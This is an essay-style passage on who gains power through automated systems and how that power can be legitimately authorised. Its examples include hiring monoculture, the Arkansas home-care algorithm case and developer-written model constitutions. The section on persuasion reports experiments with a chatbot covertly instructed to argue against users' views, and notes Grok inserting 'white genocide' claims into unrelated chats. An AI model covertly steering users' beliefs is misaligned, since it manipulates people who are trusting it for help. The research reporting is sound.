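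The home-care model mainly affects what people may have. The COVID-19 pandemic provided another clear example of power over options. Health authorities wanted phone apps to help trace people's contacts, but the apps worked well on most phones only if they used Apple and Google's own Bluetooth protocol. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not supplement the work of human contact tracers. Lazar does not judge whether they struck the right balance, but objects that public health authorities should have made that decision. A map that listed only the agencies issuing the apps would have left out Apple and Google, which made the most important choice.

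Search engines show how a system can determine what people know. The company that runs one has to decide which of countless pages about vaccines come first, and Lazar argues that no ordering is neutral because people disagree about which information matters. The company therefore cannot avoid exercising power, even if it means well, and its intentions can change under a new owner.

Lazar measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how large and dependable an effect the holder can have on someone. Automation can raise it without making any penalty harsher. For example, a lender whose software disables a car after a missed payment has more power over the borrower than one who must send a debt collector. Scope is how much of a person's life the power affects, and concentration is how many people one holder can affect. In the home-care programme, the degree is high because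 the hours of care determine whether someone can wash and eat, and the scope is about the same as it was under the nurses. The main change is in concentration. A nurse who gave too little weight to the risk of falling harmed the people she visited, whereas the same mistake in the model can affect everyone in the programme.

It is less clear whether the model should have its own entry on the map. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some advanced AI systems have become centres of power, and that policy should treat them as a fourth actor in society beside people, the state and enterprises. This claim is about what the systems do, and it leaves open whether any of them is conscious. Lazar offers a usable test, under which a system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect her, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective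 control of anyone else. The home-care model fails the last condition, because the vendor can change it and the agency can stop using it. Listing it as an actor would let the vendor and the agency shift blame onto it. A large network of agents that acts faster than its operators can follow might pass the test, and an overseer would then need to record that nobody on the map effectively controls it.

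### How AI systems may shape norms

Lazar's account covers more than individual decisions. A norm is a shared expectation about what people may do or say, or about what counts as doing something well. Abiri argues that private companies now set norms of speech, visibility and access on a massive scale, outside the institutions the public recognises as having the authority to do so. If that is right, a map of who has power over whom is incomplete if it lists only decisions, because some people are subject to a system that has never made a decision about them.

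A social media company chooses which posts to promote and which to remove, and its engineers have to turn the company's aims into something they can measure, such as clicks or time spent on the site. People who want an audience then learn what the ranking rewards and write accordingly. Lazar reports that ranking by engagement spread radicalising misinformation, and that researchers inside Meta recognised the harm. This is evidence about what people saw, but supporting the claim about norms would also require measuring how far their expectations of one another changed.

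Companies have tried to answer the complaint by letting users appeal. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body, reviews moderation decisions and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such procedures can help make a company's moderation legitimate but can't justify giving it so much power over public speech. A power map would show that users can object through the board, but that Meta still holds the same power over their speech.

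### When many employers share a model

Vendors can also gain power when many deployers use the same model, because its criteria for a good applicant or a safe borrower can become the standard for a whole sector. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that firms sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than if each used an independent but less accurate method. The public, though, worries mostly about applicants whom every firm rejects.

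Bommasani and colleagues looked for such applicants in pymetrics records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and the researchers treat this as rejection because employers had too many applications to read. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, more than chance would predict. For comparison, the researchers examined an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. The number of applicants whom every firm rejected in that study was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce.

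Some of this uniformity has a mechanical cause. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so a rejection by one company guaranteed a rejection by any other that used the same model. The vendor also kept each applicant's results from 12 standard games and reused them if the applicant applied elsewhere within 330 days. If somebody played badly because they were on a noisy bus, those results could count against them with the next employer, even if it used a different model. The shared data may therefore matter as much as the shared models, and an overseer who checked only whether two employers used the same model would miss the shared data.

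Repeated rejection could also reflect differences between applicants. If the games measured something that every job needs, the same people would do poorly even under entirely separate systems. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance at work, but they did run every applicant through every model and found that each applicant would have been recommended by at least one. Under more realistic patterns of application, people would need to apply to 25 positions for fewer than 0.1% of them to be rejected everywhere, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. However, most people in the data applied only once, so the 4% describes an unusually persistent minority.

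Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared model excludes more people from work. Raghavan helped to formalise monoculture and is familiar with its risks. They imagine three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If both firms use the same ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last and gets no job in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs, and the same candidate gets no job in 12. Her chance of unemployment is one in three either way. When the number of jobs and applicants is fixed, the same number of people miss out, because a firm that can't have its first choice hires someone further down its list.

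They more readily accept a different objection, that separate algorithms draw on more varied information and try out more kinds of candidate. A possible answer is to combine the separate algorithms into a single larger one, though they are unsure whether that is practical. They also point out that a single ranking may make discrimination easier to find and correct.

Bommasani and colleagues count people whom the software kept from human consideration, while Hedden and Raghavan count people without jobs. A shared model could increase the first number without changing the second. Hedden and Raghavan think being considered has little value if no job follows, although they allow that an interview may give someone practice or confidence.

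Their argument is persuasive for jobs but less so for benefits, because a home-care programme does not have a fixed number of places that pass to the next person in line. If ten states bought the same model and it underestimated the needs of people with a rare illness, those people would lose hours in all ten, and others would not necessarily gain them. The argument also does not weaken the concern about power. Even if the number of unemployed people stayed the same, one vendor would have more say over who they were. Lazar makes this point about COMPAS, a score used in bail decisions, arguing that the chief executive of the company behind it could affect cases across many jurisdictions in a way that no official outside the legislature or the courts could before.

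### When developers decide what a chatbot will say

Developers also write rules for what their chatbots will discuss, refuse or recommend, and some publish them. Lazar notes that a refusal takes away an option, such as making an image of a celebrity, and argues that a developer enforcing such rules is partly governing its users. These rules could also shape beliefs. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed at once. A developer might instead give its chatbot a slant too slight for users to notice, so it matters how persuasive chatbots are.

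AI systems can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public.

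Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. An audience that can't filter out errors depends on whoever builds and instructs the model, which gives the developer more power over that audience than a human persuader's employer would have.

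The AI also changed how much people donated. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more than the neutral group.

Most of these effects faded. Among the people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An expectation shared by a whole society would have to last longer than that, or people would have to hear the message repeatedly.

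Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested that second possibility in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones and had registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary version, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

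Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The estimate for covert argument is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. On a broader scale of attitudes, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's effect.

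The covert chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. This rarity does not fully explain the chatbot's small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to recommend it, which suggests that a company that tried covert persuasion might lose customers.

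The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company can quietly change its users' views on a policy by altering a chatbot's instructions, but weaker evidence about a developer that slants answers on subjects its users raise themselves. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that case. Participants discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Lazar cites a similar 2023 finding by Jakesch and colleagues that writing with a politically opinionated language model shapes the writer's beliefs.

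Small effects can matter when one company reaches very many people. Lazar observes that influencing each voter by a fraction of a per cent may give little power over any one of them but a great deal over an evenly divided electorate. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. They also expect outside auditors to be able to detect a chatbot's slant, since it has to appear in what the chatbot says.

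None of these experiments measured a norm. Participants gave their opinions of a policy or had a chance to donate, and a person can change her mind about basic income without changing her view of what is acceptable for others to say about it. Lazar's definition of power also includes showing someone true evidence, so a persuasive chatbot may be exercising power without doing anything wrong. The claim that AI systems shape norms remains plausible, but there is better evidence for some of its steps than for the whole. An overseer mapping who gains power over whom could reasonably include a developer because of its influence over what users read and believe, and leave open how much shared expectations have changed.

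### Whether any of this power is new

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, challenges the idea that AI needs its own democratic approval. Among other objections, the paper argues that calls for broader public participation in AI answer no real demand for legitimation and duplicate existing governance. As Stone and Mittelstadt report the argument, AI usually operates inside institutions that were already coercive, or else does not make coercion more pervasive. For example, a benefits agency could cut people's hours long before it bought a model. If the legislature properly gave it that power, a better tool for using it would not need fresh approval, just as a new filing system would not. Himmelreich doesn't think existing institutions are good enough, and recommends making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

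Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the amount of coercion is irrelevant, because they demand justification whenever power changes hands or changes in kind. A vendor that chooses the target has entered a relation that used to exist between the recipient and the state, even if the number of cuts stays the same.

The reply answers Himmelreich's objection but risks implying that every change in a relation needs new legitimation. Agencies hire staff, redesign forms and switch suppliers all the time, and each of these changes a relation a little. Legitimating every change would leave agencies little time for other work. Stone and Mittelstadt partly guard against this by asking whether the new party makes substantive decisions about policy, which is a better test than whether it is new. The firm that prints the agency's letters is also a new party, but it makes no decisions about anyone's care.

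Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, respond to the claim that existing democratic law makes further democratic control of AI unnecessary. Laws such as the EU's AI Act leave developers and deployers a wide range of choices, many of which matter greatly to people who have no comparable power over them. They argue that if a law permits generative AI only when its output carries a watermark, the public has not decided that firms may replace their translators with it. They accept that when a legitimate law specifically permits or forbids something, no further democratic decision is necessary in principle. The disagreement is then about how much a particular law leaves open in practice. The dispute continues. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that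 they consider misconceptions, while allowing that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

An overseer can investigate how much the law leaves open without first settling the philosophical questions. If a program pays an aide by multiplying a recipient's approved hours by an hourly rate fixed in the statute, its author has no power over the recipient or the aide, because any competent programmer would produce the same payments. To check its existing model, the home-care agency could ask a second vendor to build one from the programme's rules alone. If the two models disagreed about many people and neither had broken a rule, the choice of vendor would be affecting who receives care. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both vendors might have made the same unauthorised choice.

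The agency could also check the model by running it on people whom nurses assessed carefully last year. Independent assessors would then examine each difference, because a low error rate wouldn't show why the model and the nurses disagreed. If a nurse misapplied a rule that the model applied correctly, the model is carrying out the existing power more faithfully. If the difference comes from a weight that nobody with authority adopted, somebody has made a new rule.

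The overseer should also find out whether the officials who answered for the old decisions can still change the new ones, and whether recipients can leave and object as they could before. The home-care agency can show that it already had the general power to set hours, and that recipients never had much chance to leave. It cannot show the same for the vendor's target and questionnaire, the threshold that nobody can vary in an individual case, or the loss of the nurse's power to make an exception, so it needs authority for those changes.

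## Authorising a system before it is used

The home-care agency could seek authority for the changes that came with the vendor's model by asking the recipients to agree, offering reasons that everyone could accept, or going to the legislature. Stone and Mittelstadt examine these three sources of authority, which philosophers developed with states in mind. Stone and Mittelstadt don't expect any single source to suit every system, because the right method depends on the kind of power involved and how burdensome it is to authorise.

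### Consent

If a person freely gives someone else a power over her, using that power carries out her own choice. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that her consent is valid only if she knows enough to reach a considered decision and has a reasonable alternative to agreeing.

Automated systems often fail the first condition because people don't know that a deployer is using one. The deployer can tell them, but explaining the system is harder. Some people will never understand how a complex model works, and being informed also requires knowing about its training data and how staff use its results. Stone and Mittelstadt consider the second condition the more serious obstacle, because people often can't avoid a system without giving up something they need. They conclude that consent can at best authorise systems whose decisions matter little. Relying on consent more widely would also leave poor people,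 who have the fewest alternatives, most exposed to systems that lack authority.

If the home-care agency sent all 10,000 recipients a consent form and warned that anyone who refused would lose her aides, nearly everyone would sign, but the signatures would show only that they needed help with washing and meals. The agency could instead let anyone choose a nurse's visit. If the nurse came just as quickly, recipients would lose little by refusing the model. They could also choose sensibly without understanding the software, as long as the agency told them that the model cuts care for one person in five, that about one in seven of those cuts is wrong, and how nurses compare on both figures. Whether consent can justify using the model therefore depends partly on how the deployer arranges the service. But current recipients can't by themselves authorise a rule for dividing public money between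 them and future applicants.

### Public reason

The philosopher John Rawls accepted that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality. He held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Citizens must defend those essentials with public reasons, which draw on widely accepted beliefs, common sense and uncontroversial science. In 2018 Reuben Binns proposed extending the idea to algorithms. When a system's deployer disagrees with a person subject to its decisions, public reasons would give them common ground and limit what the deployer may do.

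Stone and Mittelstadt object that this relies too heavily on public reason. Rawls reserved public reason for basic rights and the main institutions of society, where he thought citizens share enough beliefs to reach answers. He said that many political questions lie outside that area. A deployer has to settle much more detailed questions, such as how many harmless defendants a court may detain to stop one dangerous one. The answer depends on what detention does to someone's job, health and family, and reasonable people weigh those effects differently.

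The home-care threshold raises the same difficulty. Suppose the agency could set it so that the model cut hours for 1,200 people instead of 2,000, with wrong cuts falling from 300 to 100 and correct cuts from 1,700 to 1,100. Then 600 more people would keep hours that the programme's rules don't give them, and the agency would have less money for anyone else. One citizen might find this acceptable in order to spare 200 people a wrong cut, and another might not, without either being unreasonable. Public reason would exclude a threshold that the agency chose because people in group B seldom complain, but it wouldn't settle this disagreement.

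Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. Some systems may influence major institutions so heavily that they belong to the basic structure of society, as Iason Gabriel has argued, and a small group such as a profession may share enough beliefs to settle detailed questions. Stone and Mittelstadt are arguably too hard on Binns, who proposed public reason as a constraint on power. A constraint can exclude bad justifications without identifying the best threshold. An overseer could reject any choice that the agency can't defend in terms its recipients could accept, then send the remaining options to someone entitled to choose among them.

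### Democratic authorisation

Democratic theories start from a different complaint about power, that some people decide for others who have no comparable say. Democracy addresses this by giving every citizen equal influence over the rules. This suits questions like the threshold, because citizens can keep disagreeing about the answer as long as each has an equal part in choosing it.

Following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, Stone and Mittelstadt argue that citizens needn't vote on software themselves to have equal influence. Elected representatives can preserve enough equality if voters choose them in fair elections, know what policies they plan and can contest what they do. A legislature could set limits for automated decision systems and let experts make the technical decisions within them, just as it sets capital requirements for insurers and forbids them to discriminate, but lets them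 set each premium. Because some citizens in every real democracy have more money and influence than others, Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an imperfect process can still confer some of it. They are cautiously optimistic about this source of authority, and clearly prefer it to the other two.

In the home-care programme, the hard part would be deciding what counts as technical. The legislature could safely let the vendor choose between two statistical methods that produce nearly the same hours. The threshold determines whether 300 people or 100 wrongly lose care, even though it looks technical because it is a number. If the legislature merely told the agency to use an objective tool, the agency and the vendor would still choose the threshold, and the vote would authorise much less than it appeared to. The comparison with insurance makes this easy to miss, because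 a customer who dislikes a premium can usually try another insurer.

Equal influence also gives the recipients little protection, because they are a small share of the state's voters and a majority could properly authorise a system that treats them badly. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that shifting power does not guarantee any particular outcome. Their argument concerns who may decide, so due process and equal protection are still needed to limit what is decided.

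It is also uncertain how much people value influence for its own sake. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which the experimenters donated to organisations from a list of ten. By default, the organisation was chosen at random, but participants could pay for a say in the choice. They paid more when they stood to gain more influence, and those with more influence also complied better with the tax. But most correctly expected other people to favour organisations that they too found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say largely to direct the money where they wanted it to go. The experiment doesn't establish who has a right to decide, and home care matters far more to people than a small donation. But it does suggest that a recipient who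 loses hours of care she needs may take little comfort in the legislature's approval of the model.

### How public law authorises a rule

In public law, democratic authorisation usually takes several steps. The legislature enacts a statute that creates a programme, sets its purposes and delegates power to an agency. The agency fills in the details by making rules that bind people much as the statute does. Since voters did not elect the officials who write these rules, the law commonly requires notice and comment, in which the agency publishes its proposal, gives the public time to respond and considers the responses before adopting a rule. A separate duty requires the agency to notify an individual about a decision in her own case.

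Arkansas generally requires agencies to give 30 days' notice of a proposed rule and an opportunity to comment. *Section 25-15-204* of the Arkansas Code also requires them to consider evidence about the need for the rule, its consequences and the alternatives to it. An agency can skip the notice period if it explains in writing that imminent peril to public health, safety or welfare, or a federal law or regulation, requires faster action. Such an emergency rule needs legislative approval and lasts no more than 120 days.

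German constitutional law makes some of these links explicit. Engel explains that the government may interfere with someone's freedom or property only if a statute expressly allows it, and that the officials who do so must owe their positions to a government that parliament has chosen. A private body may exercise delegated public power only with a specific justification, such as superior expertise. An overseer could usefully ask the home-care vendor for the same kind of justification, even if local law doesn't require it, because the vendor makes choices that would otherwise fall to public officials.

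### The Arkansas home-care case

The Arkansas Department of Human Services missed one of these steps when it replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm. The nurses had used a questionnaire of more than 280 questions since 2013 but still set each person's hours themselves, according to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet from Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers sued the department. In January 2016 the department merged two programmes into one, called ARChoices. Nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) now sorted each person into one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group received a fixed number of hours.

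The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains in *Court Ordered Information* that it made the change because the federal Medicaid agency had approved the merged programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. The state also said that the old method was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Recipients replied that there was little evidence of such bias, according to IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an extract from a 2018 article in The Verge.

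In May 2016 a department review found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said that a substantial share of people had gained hours, but Legal Aid complained that the department had supplied no data on the size of the gains or losses. Seven recipients who later sued had been getting between 40 and 56 hours of care a week. They lost an average of 43% of their care, although their conditions had not improved. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017) reported that they had gone without meals and sat in their own waste. People with severe losses are more likely to go to a lawyer, so 43% is probably well above the typical cut.

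Some of the errors were in the software. During a federal trial, the department's program and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client. The recipients' lawyers also found that the calculations left out whether someone had cerebral palsy or diabetes, according to a 2021 Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *When a wildly irrational algorithm makes crucial healthcare decisions*. A single point, such as one for a fever in the last three days, could greatly change a person's hours for the year.

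The department itself had chosen how many hours each group would receive, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers. Even if the software had sorted everyone correctly, nobody could have checked whether the hours were justified.

Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor whose system Arkansas had adopted, defended the algorithm but not the way the state introduced it. He normally advises governments to let existing recipients keep their hours of care or to adjust them gradually, and to give staff some room to change the results. He said Arkansas officials did not listen. He compared the algorithm to his washing machine in complexity and said that people would eventually have to trust that "a bunch of smart people" had chosen well. This appeal to expert judgement is a weak defence of what Arkansas did, because the state had not followed all of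 his advice.

Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, took the department to federal court first. In November 2016, the judge in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, ruled for her on the notice she had received but dismissed her claim that the department lacked ascertainable standards. Such standards are ones that a person can find out and that limit officials' discretion. The department kept using the algorithm.

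The seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017, challenging how the Arkansas Department of Human Services had adopted its rule. A temporary order soon protected only their hours. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had properly adopted a rule allowing it. He based his order on inadequate public notice rather than on the algorithm's errors. The department had given notice of its new programme but, by its own account, the judge found that it had not told people exactly what was changing in the assessments or how much the change mattered.

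Three days later the department took an emergency rule containing the same method to a legislative subcommittee, which approved it. Griffen called the emergency "manufactured" and held the department in contempt. The official who had signed the justification testified to knowing of no facts that established an imminent peril. In *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two. The majority held that Griffen's order had required only a properly adopted rule and that the department had followed the emergency procedure. Chief Justice Kemp, dissenting, thought the important question was whether the department should have used that procedure at all. The majority was deciding whether the department had disobeyed the order's express terms, so its ruling does not establish that the emergency was real.

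Meanwhile, the department had started again, taking public comments and holding five hearings around the state, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Disabled recipients testified that the algorithm had reduced their care to inadequate levels. The newspaper's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* reports that legislators noted this testimony and approved the rule without objection. The rule took effect on 1 October 2018, and Griffen lifted his ban a week later. By then almost 2,400 applications were waiting, and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their annual assessment.

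Arkansas was lawfully using the same algorithm again by October 2018, although the Guardian reports that the courts threw out the system that year. The state switched to a different method in January 2019, under rules that legislators had approved the month before. By April, about 30 people had told Legal Aid that the new assessment had ended their care because it rated their needs either too low or too high. A later lawsuit by three disabled people over improper cuts and terminations ended in August 2023, when the department agreed to pay $460,000 and change its practices, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

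The case shows unusually clearly that the legal authority to use a system is separate from the system's quality. In October 2018 the department had a legal authority that it had lacked in 2016, but its method was the same. State rulemaking alone could not have brought back the nurses, even if recipients hoped that proper procedure would. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an email in which the federal Medicaid agency said it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

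With adequate notice in 2015, recipients might have asked why the calculations ignored cerebral palsy, or demanded the gradual transition that Fries recommends, before 4,000 people lost hours. When they commented in 2018, the department had already been defending the system in court for two years. It is unclear whether their testimony contributed to the change of method in 2019. The late challenge also harmed people who were waiting for an assessment, which is another reason to settle a system's authority before anyone depends on it.

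### Rules for private systems

A private company can usually change its software without notice and comment. It may already have the authority to use an AI system, since general laws permit companies to lend, hire and sell. But those laws barely cover the judgements that developers build into AI models. Engel and colleagues gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. When the sacrifice meant pushing a person off a bridge or letting a patient die, Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to make it, while the other three were quite willing. A hospital or an insurer that builds on one of these models may therefore adopt moral judgements that it never considered.

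Abiri asks how law can help make such power acceptable to the people under it. Abiri uses "thin legality" to mean that law has the right form, with rules that are public, stable, consistently applied and limited to future conduct. "Thick legality" adds authorship, which means that the political community makes the rules through institutions it recognises, hears the reasons for them and can object.

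Thin legality affects what people believe even on its own. Abiri cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone raised the perceived legitimacy of government policies, including online censorship, though less than signs of fair treatment did. This should worry overseers as much as it encourages them, because legal form could also make a badly authorised AI system look legitimate. Abiri calls this risk "legitimacy-washing", citing companies that set up policies and review boards without changing what they do. The Arkansas emergency rule had little more than thin legality. The department completed the required steps and a legislative panel approved the rule, but the public had no chance to comment.

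Abiri offers three principles for going further. Integration means making rules through institutions that people already regard as entitled to make them. The home-care agency would therefore adopt its threshold in a public rule rather than in a contract with the vendor. Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms that people know, so that they can anticipate how a system will treat them. The agency would publish a short rulebook listing the factors that affect someone's hours, and log each change. Contestation means giving people an impartial second look that can change both the decision and the rule behind it. If appeals about family help repeatedly succeeded, the agency would reconsider the questionnaire.

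Abiri's most ambitious proposal is public constitutional AI. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method for steering a model with a written set of principles, and in Abiri's version the public would write them. The text would state a system's purposes, what it must never do, how it should trade one value against another, and who may depart from the rules. A statute or agency rule could adopt the text for a government system, and a code supervised by a regulator could do so for a private one. Representative groups of citizens would hear opposing arguments and make proposals, and the adopting body would have to accept each proposal or explain why not. Auditors could then compare the model's behaviour with the text. Abiri would reserve this process for systems with substantial effects on speech, opportunity or legal outcomes.

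It is harder to say which public should write the rules for a model used worldwide. Abiri doubts that a single global text would win recognition everywhere, and suggests a common set of rules with local additions. Someone would still have to resolve conflicts between the two, and they would need authority too. Abiri is also concerned with perceived legitimacy, so the three principles are best read as predictions about what people will accept. There is a stronger case that thick legality confers an actual right to decide, because it overlaps with democratic authorisation.

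### What developers publish and whom they ask

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec resemble such a constitution. Each describes in ordinary language how the company wants its models to behave. Publication gives them some of the benefits of thin legality, since an outsider can compare a model's conduct with the text and one version with the next. The companies write the documents themselves and decide when to change them, and OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts on the constitution it published in January 2026, but kept the final decision.

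Anthropic and OpenAI have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, which had roughly a 50% overlap with its own constitution. It kept its own constitution for Claude but later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. Where the two differed, OpenAI made some changes to the document and declined to make others.

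Both companies changed their rules as a result of these exercises, but participants had input without authorship in Abiri's sense. The companies set up the exercises and chose which results to use, and no participant could require them to answer. A home-care recipient commenting on a proposed state rule may also have little influence, but she can ask a court to enforce the procedure, as the seven recipients in Arkansas did.

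### Whether more participation would help

Himmelreich, who thinks that calls to democratise AI largely duplicate existing government, has three further objections to involving more people in more decisions. The first is that participation takes time and money, which creates injustices of its own. He also argues that the public can overlook moral problems, and that broad participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to ask for it. All three objections have some force in home care. A recipient who can't get out of bed without an aide would find it much harder to attend a hearing than an official who is paid to be there. People in group A, who lose hours less often, may not think to ask about group B. The 300 people whose hours were wrongly cut need them restored more than they need a place on a panel.

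Stone and Mittelstadt disagree with Himmelreich about whether new systems need fresh authority, but they share his preference for existing legislatures and regulators over new participatory bodies. Their dispute is therefore smaller in practice than in philosophy, and neither side would have all 10,000 recipients vote on the questionnaire. The drawbacks of participation are also a stronger argument against badly designed consultation than against consultation in general. The agency could send staff to people's homes, pay recipients for their time and make sure it hears from both groups.

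An agency may also consult people after making up its mind, then cite the consultation as authority. Abiri's remedy includes credible representation, public records and a duty to respond. An overseer can also look at the order of events. If the agency signed a five-year contract with the vendor before inviting comments, the comments could hardly have affected the main decision. The overseer should also check whether the notice described the choice that mattered. Arkansas told the public about a new programme without adequately explaining the new way of setting hours, so people could have taken part in good faith and never discussed the algorithm. An agency that changes nothing after a consultation may have had good reasons, so its written answers to the comments are better evidence than the number of changes it made.

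### The choices to put on record

An authorising body can approve only the choices it is shown. For the home-care model, the record should cover at least the following.

| Choice | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | The statute that allows the agency to set hours with a model, and any federal condition on the method |
| Target | Whether the model predicts what nurses used to award or what people need, and why |
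| Data | The questions, the past cases the model learned from, and the evidence behind the hours it awards |
| Threshold | The expected result of each option, such as 2,000 cuts with 300 wrong or 1,200 cuts with 100 wrong, for groups A and B separately |
| Exceptions | Who may depart from the model's result, and on what grounds |
| Alternatives | How nurses alone, and nurses who see the model's recommendation, would perform |
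| Transition | Whether current recipients keep their hours, lose them gradually or lose them at once |
| Public comments | What people proposed, and why the agency accepted or rejected it |
| Later changes | What the vendor may alter alone, what needs new approval, and when the authorisation expires |

The legislature could decide the target, limit the number of mistaken cuts to care, and require a power to make exceptions, then leave the agency to set the exact threshold by a rule open to public comment. The vendor could correct a programming error without asking anyone, because the correction would restore what the legislature and the agency had approved. If the vendor wanted to drop the question about family help because the answers were slow to process, the agency would have to propose a new rule, because the change would affect who receives care.

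## Deciding how much process a person is owed

Even with full authority from the legislature, the home-care model will be wrong about some of the people whose hours it cuts. Public comment on the rule doesn't let them show that the agency has misapplied it to them. In the United States, the Constitution sometimes guarantees that chance. Courts first ask whether a government made the decision, and then whether the decision took away someone's life, liberty or property. They ask what process the government owed that person, and when, only if both answers are yes.

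### Whether a government is acting

The home-care agency belongs to a state, so the Fourteenth Amendment binds it. Buying the model from a vendor doesn't change this, because the agency still cuts the hours. It is less obvious whether the amendment applies where a company makes the decision itself. New York, for example, pays private companies called managed long-term care plans to work out how much home care people need under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In *Bellin v. McDonald* (2026), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, wrote that these plans "act on the State's behalf". It judged New York's procedures by constitutional standards without separately discussing whether the plans counted as part of the government.

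The Supreme Court treats a private organization as a government actor only in a few situations, such as when a government compels its decision, acts jointly with it, or gives it a function that only governments have traditionally performed. A company making ordinary lending or hiring decisions for its own purposes is not in any of these situations.

### Whether the person has a protected interest

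In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court settled that welfare payments can be a protected interest. New York City had stopped public assistance payments to several people. The Court described welfare as a "statutory entitlement" for those who qualify, and held that a government can't avoid due process by calling it a privilege. The opinion quoted the legal scholar Charles Reich, who had pointed out that much modern wealth, from a doctor's licence to an airline's routes, is also granted by governments.

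Under later Supreme Court decisions, a benefit counts as a person's property only if she has a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, not just a need for it or an expectation of getting it. Whether she has such a claim depends on how far the rules limit officials. She has a protected interest if officials must grant the benefit once she meets the conditions, even if it takes judgement to decide whether she meets them, but not if they may refuse someone who meets every condition.

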